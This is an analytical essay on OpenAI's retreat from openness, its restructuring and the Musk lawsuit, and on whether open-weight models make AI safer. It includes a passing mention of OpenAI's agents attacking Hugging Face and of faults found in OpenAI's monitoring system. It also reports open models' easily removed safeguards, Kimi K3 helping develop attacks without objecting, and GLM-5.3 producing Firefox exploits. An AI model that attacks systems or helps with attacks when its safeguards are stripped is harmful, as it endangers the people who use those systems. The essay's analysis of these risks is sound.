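OpenAI has done better at keeping the Charter's promise about safety research. It publishes test results with its major models, and has reported to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how it classifies risks, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". The phrase implies that such work used to stay inside the company.

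### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its board

In early 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, worked out that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year in computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations. By its own account, the nonprofit has received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit, whose investors could earn returns up to a limit.

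In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would support charitable work in areas such as health care and education. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted a different arrangement. Not For Private Gain considers it a substantial improvement on the proposal but still a loss for the public. The new company has no cap on investors' profits.

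The nonprofit came out of this with about 26% of the company. Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The 26% is the nonprofit's share of the company's value, and its control over the board doesn't depend on it. A special class of stock gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, so it could sell half of its 26% stake and still choose the board. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control". That would be a fair summary if OpenAI's shareholders elected its directors, as they do in an ordinary company.

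The nonprofit may have less power in practice than it does formally. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, leads the safety committee, which can halt a release. He testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. OpenAI had agreed to name a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, but had not done so by September.

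### The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024:

- 2016: OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".
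- 2018: The sentence about sharing openly disappears.
- 2021: OpenAI now intends to develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it.
- 2022: The word "safely" appears, in a mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity".
- 2024: One sentence replaces the whole text. OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The last change removed "safely", along with a statement that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Gioino reports that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the texts she reprints include it only for 2022 and 2023, though the older versions mention "safe" AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it will be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission statement mentions it. OpenAI had said when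 it announced the restructuring that its new wording served the same goal of benefiting humanity.

Ebrahim's concern is reasonable, but the edit is weaker evidence of a new attitude than it looks, because the 2024 sentence is almost the same as the one in the 2018 Charter. The restructuring agreements also require the company to adopt the Charter and to put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. The 2018 change received less attention but matters more for openness. That year, OpenAI stopped telling the tax authority that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities, and it warned the public in its new Charter to expect fewer publications.

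### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started the rival developer xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI the next year. In his complaint, he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing the "Yup" email and others in which Musk sought majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI or a merger with his car company, Tesla. OpenAI chose which emails to publish first, but the emails make it hard for Musk to argue that he always expected OpenAI to share everything.

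Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to Fortune (2026), leaving two claims for the jury. One was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for its intended purpose. The other was that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

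On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that no binding agreement required it to remain a nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. The jury did not rule on that argument because it had been told to stop if the claims were out of time, and no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

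The rest of the case continues. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, and OpenAI has counterclaims against them. In July the judge appointed a mediator for every claim without a final judgment (MLex, 2026). Musk has promised to appeal against the May decision and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that, as of August 2026, the court had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. The appeal that some press reports describe as already under way is in a different case, about xAI's trade secrets, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

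### Was it a broken promise?

OpenAI planned to become less open. Sutskever's email shows that its leaders discussed this within weeks of the launch, and in 2018 the Charter said publicly that OpenAI would publish less. Anyone who joined or donated after that had been warned. People who came in the first months have a stronger complaint, because they had heard a more generous account of OpenAI's openness than the founders were discussing among themselves.

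But OpenAI had announced that it would keep secrets for safety. That plan fits the delay of GPT-2 well, GPT-3 only in part, and GPT-4 poorly, since Sutskever himself ranked competition first among the reasons for secrecy. If the "About" page counts as a promise, OpenAI broke it with GPT-4. The company has since used "openness" to mean that a great many people can use its products. That could be good for the public, but it is not one of the five kinds of openness, and every company that sells to consumers wants the same.

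A binding pledge would have needed precise terms and someone with the right to enforce them. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation did promise that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI should be held to the plain text of its articles. But "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the decision to the board, and the right to take a charity to court over its purpose usually belongs to an attorney general, not to researchers.

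The founders could have written a stricter rule, such as one requiring OpenAI to publish each model's weights within a year unless an independent panel found in writing that this would be dangerous. They could have put the rule in the certificate and required an attorney general's consent to change it. Donors could have made the same rule a condition of their gifts, with a right to get their money back. Even then, donors would have had to act quickly. OpenAI became less open gradually over several years, and Musk's case failed because he waited too long to object.

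A strict duty to publish would also have had a drawback, because OpenAI would have had to release the weights of models like those that attacked Hugging Face or persuade an outside panel to let it keep them private.

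## Whether openness makes AI safer

Attackers and defenders can both use an open model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents partly with GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai had published in June 2026. Three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass the same model's safeguards. Whether openness makes AI safer depends on which side gains more from openness and on how it affects the race between developers.

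### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders find faults developers miss, that safety researchers need access to the models they study, and that wide access stops a few companies from holding all the power.

The claim about faults comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a bug. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argued that everyone can see an open model's weaknesses, but that this also lets people fix them. The comparison is limited because nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights to find and correct a fault, as a programmer can with lines of code. Even if the developer retrains the model to remove a fault, the old copies still have it, and people who want the fault will keep them. Outsiders can also find faults without open weights, as METR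 and Redwood did in OpenAI's monitoring system, though they needed OpenAI's permission.

The claim about research is stronger. Some experiments require a model's weights, such as examining its internal activity or retraining it to see how its behaviour changes. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its own safety research depends on access to weights. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, adds a reason to think that outsiders help safety more than capability. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety, because they can see a weak model fail, while an unsafe one may seem fine.

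A developer can instead give selected researchers access to a closed model, as OpenAI did with Transluce in November. This lets them study the strongest models. But the developer chooses the researchers and the terms, so open weights matter most for research that no developer would invite.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent "mass concentration of power", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Krakovna (2016) had already written in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of a small group building AGI and determining its values. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that governments could interfere more easily with people's access to AI if there were only a few closed providers.

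Open models let customers leave closed-model providers. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%.

But people who can run an open model can't necessarily build the next one. Meta's largest open model runs on two Apple desktop computers, while a company with a data centre can run thousands of copies and train a successor. If everyone has the same algorithms, the owners of the most computing power have the advantage. Bostrom thinks this would roughly preserve the influence of those who are already rich and powerful, provided that hardware, rather than the lack of some new idea, limits AI progress.

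### The case against openness

Critics reply that nobody can recall open weights, that users can remove the safeguards, and that sharing helps rivals catch up.

Losing control of published weights matters less if the model is not dangerous, and old models often become less dangerous as defences improve. Attackers presumably have little use for the LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023, since much better open models now exist. But if a model could help people make a biological weapon for which there was no defence, its weights would stay dangerous until someone developed a vaccine or other protection.

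A developer can do some of its checking before publication. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During those weeks, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

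Two weeks is a short time for everyone else. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Testing before release matters most for open models, but the White House's voluntary tests for hacking ability reportedly cover only some closed models.

There is good evidence that safeguards on open models are weak. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. According to The Decoder, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped develop attacks without objecting. Safeguards on closed models also fail, but the models' developers can repair them.

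According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta gave its latest open model extra safety training for this reason and says the model met the company's own release criteria. The AI Security Institute thinks that several methods together could meaningfully reduce the risk of open models, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

The evidence that sharing helps rivals is less direct. A company that can download a finished model saves some work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best weights secret, and open models still trail theirs by only months. Rivals hire one another's researchers, repeat one another's discoveries, and train their models on closed models' answers (distillation), so secrecy apparently slows them only a little.

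Many of the people in this argument have money at stake, though that doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic, which published a report in September calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, loses customers like Revolut to such models. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, heads Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

### Bostrom on short-term and long-term effects

When Bostrom wrote his paper, the leading AI companies published most of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly releasing source code and scientific ideas, not the weights of finished models, but much of his reasoning also applies to releasing weights.

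Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. Over a period long enough for new research, a rule that forced every developer to be open could reduce what companies earn from their inventions, and so reduce their spending on research, whereas a single developer that chose to be open would probably speed up progress. He thought faster progress would be good on balance over this period, despite military uses and other dangers.

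His long-term analysis concerns AI at or above human level, and he judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is roughly what others call alignment. The political problem is how to get the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom expects a little more openness to change the arrival date of superintelligence only modestly, which makes speed a less important consideration here. How much a change of date matters also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence soon. Someone who cares equally about all future generations should worry more about whether humanity survives its arrival.

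Openness does more damage by reducing the leading developer's advantage over its competitors. Suppose that developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. If it is a year ahead, it can finish that work and still be ahead. If everyone has the same code, it may have to choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful developer pass it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

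A closer race has a political advantage, because one group is less likely to capture all the benefits. But it also means more independent groups would have to cooperate. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, as an engineered microorganism might, then the more groups have it, the more likely it is that one of them will use it.

Some people hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because openness encourages developers to copy the same design, and every copy could have the same flaw. He reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness:

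| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risks | Good, if this reveals little else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Science and source code | Good in the short term, but risky close to advanced AI |

The last row suggests that a developer should start open and close later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Bostrom noted that a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

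He called his conclusions tentative, and his expectation that secrecy would give the leader more room to slow down has not held up well. By 2026 the leading developers kept their code and weights secret but were still in a very close race, so a developer that closed its models now would not necessarily gain much time.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016), models the AI race mathematically. Surprisingly, teams in the model can be safer when they know less about one another's progress, and even about their own.

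In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

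Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, and it has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

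Now suppose every team knows how capable all the others are. Only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. The leader can therefore be perfectly safe if its advantage is big enough, but it takes hardly any precautions when it knows its rival is almost level.

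There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take the risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
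| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, rivals are safest when they know nothing. Two bitter rivals take full precautions if they know nothing, but have a 42% chance of disaster if they know everything. Halving their enmity lowers that chance to 23%. With five bitter rivals, the danger is high however much they know.

The last row is an exception to the pattern. When enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

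These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI settles everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams cannot make agreements or learn safety techniques from one another. If being second were nearly as good as being first, a close race would give a leader much less reason to cut corners.

The model does not contradict the case for a conditional pause, which works only if each company can see whether its rival has stopped. Companies need that knowledge of a rival's conduct to enforce an agreement, whereas the teams in the model learn about capabilities and have no agreement to enforce. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the worst outcomes by reaching an agreement, and warn that secrecy can make the necessary trust harder to build.

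For the same reason, the model is a weak argument against open weights in general. Its warning about information applies most directly to test scores and announcements of progress, which closed developers publish too. Open weights might increase the danger by bringing in more teams, or reduce it by making rivals less hostile. The paper lists technology sharing as a way to reduce enmity.

### The test of marginal risk

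An open model may be able to do harm without making the world much more dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that people should measure marginal risk. This is the danger an open model adds to what someone could already do with closed models and existing tools, such as a search engine. They set out six steps:

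1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them.
4. Find evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found mostly too little evidence to establish the marginal risk either way.

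A result from October 2026 offers a better test. The research group Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 some public security fixes for the Firefox web browser that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

The threat is that a criminal works backwards from a published Firefox fix to the flaw it repairs, then attacks users before their browsers update. Skilled people could already find flaws this way, but they are scarce. The best closed models are better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but their developers can block misuse. GLM-5.3 cheaply replaces some of the skill needed, and nobody can cut off a criminal who uses it.

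The new danger also has a fairly simple remedy, which is to send out fixes sooner after they become public. That would be harder for software that runs hospital equipment or factories than for a browser that updates itself.

This makes the marginal risk real but hard to quantify. Researchers carried out the attacks, and a criminal might be less competent or have a different target. The marginal risk also depends on how often a determined criminal can get the same help from a closed model despite its safeguards. If criminals usually can, GLM-5.3 does little more than lower the price of that help.

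The test also has a weakness when many developers use it. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, a second open model of the same ability adds very little risk, and a slightly better one adds only slightly more. Each successive developer could truthfully claim that its own release made almost no difference, even though the releases together give criminals a great deal of new ability. The developer that first releases an open model with a new level of ability therefore has the most to justify.

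### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an open model adds depends largely on how long closed models have had the same ability. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from exercises that a technically minded beginner can solve to ones that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The institute also tried the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer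 simulated networks than short tasks.

On Epoch AI's general index of ability, which combines many tests, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. For hacking alone, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. Its method differs from the British institute's, so the two sets of figures don't show whether the gap in hacking has stopped closing.

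Single tests can give a very different impression. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did worse than both on a test of turning flaws into attacks.

All these figures compare release dates, but developers often use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the figures show. The British institute also warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming useful for new and more valuable tasks.

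Open models are also cheaper. The British institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only with steps that the model can sometimes complete, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the simulated attack as the others.

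People who oppose open weights can cite the short lag as a reason to act quickly. If a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January, an open one may have it by the summer, without safeguards. Defenders with early access to closed models have those months to find and fix weaknesses. The British institute calls this a preparation time, and its length depends partly on open releases.

People who favour openness can reply that closing one company's weights achieves little if another company publishes something similar a few months later. Openness has also limited the power of the leading companies, at least for now, because their customers can get a model similar to the best of a few months earlier almost free. A lag of a few months could matter much more if AI systems begin to build their own successors quickly.

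The lag also limits how long a developer can pause. In Bostrom's example, the leader needed six months to finish its controls. If open models were four months behind, they would overtake it before it finished. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lag. However, other closed developers are closer to the leader than any open model is, so for now they limit a pause more than openness does.

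### Whether developers have stayed open

Meta built its reputation in AI on open weights. It launched the Llama family in February 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, credits Meta with helping to make high-performing models available to outside developers. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

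In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. It offered selected partners a private preview and said only that it might open later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that can run on a laptop. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg asked the government to remove obstacles for American open models, which he said were losing ground to foreign ones.

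Meta then released an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports Zuckerberg's argument that a small number of companies should not hold all the advanced AI. He had made much the same case before April, but Meta still kept its best model closed for six months. It had never committed to publishing its models.

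Chinese developers have been more consistent in publishing weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* lists weights that Z.ai has published since August 2022. A delay in 2026 interrupted these releases for only two weeks. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also publish the weights of leading models. These developers may have commercial reasons to do so, because a foreign company that would not send its data to China can still run a Chinese model on its own computers. They have no obligation to continue if those reasons disappear.

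Mistral became known in 2023 for an open model, kept its stronger Mistral Large closed in February 2024, and published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks what developers disclose about their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it by scoring companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models.

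| Edition | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 |

The average score rose in 2024 partly because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information. The fall in 2025 may exaggerate how secretive companies have become, because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding and the list of companies had changed. Even so, some open-weight developers fell much further than the average. Meta had the top score in 2023, with 54, then rose to 60 in 2024 and fell to 31 in 2025. Mistral fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025.

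In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, all for closed models. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone could download their models. People who download DeepSeek's weights, for example, learn little about the data that went into the model. IBM, which also publishes weights, had the highest score, 95, so a developer can release its weights and be transparent about how it built the model.
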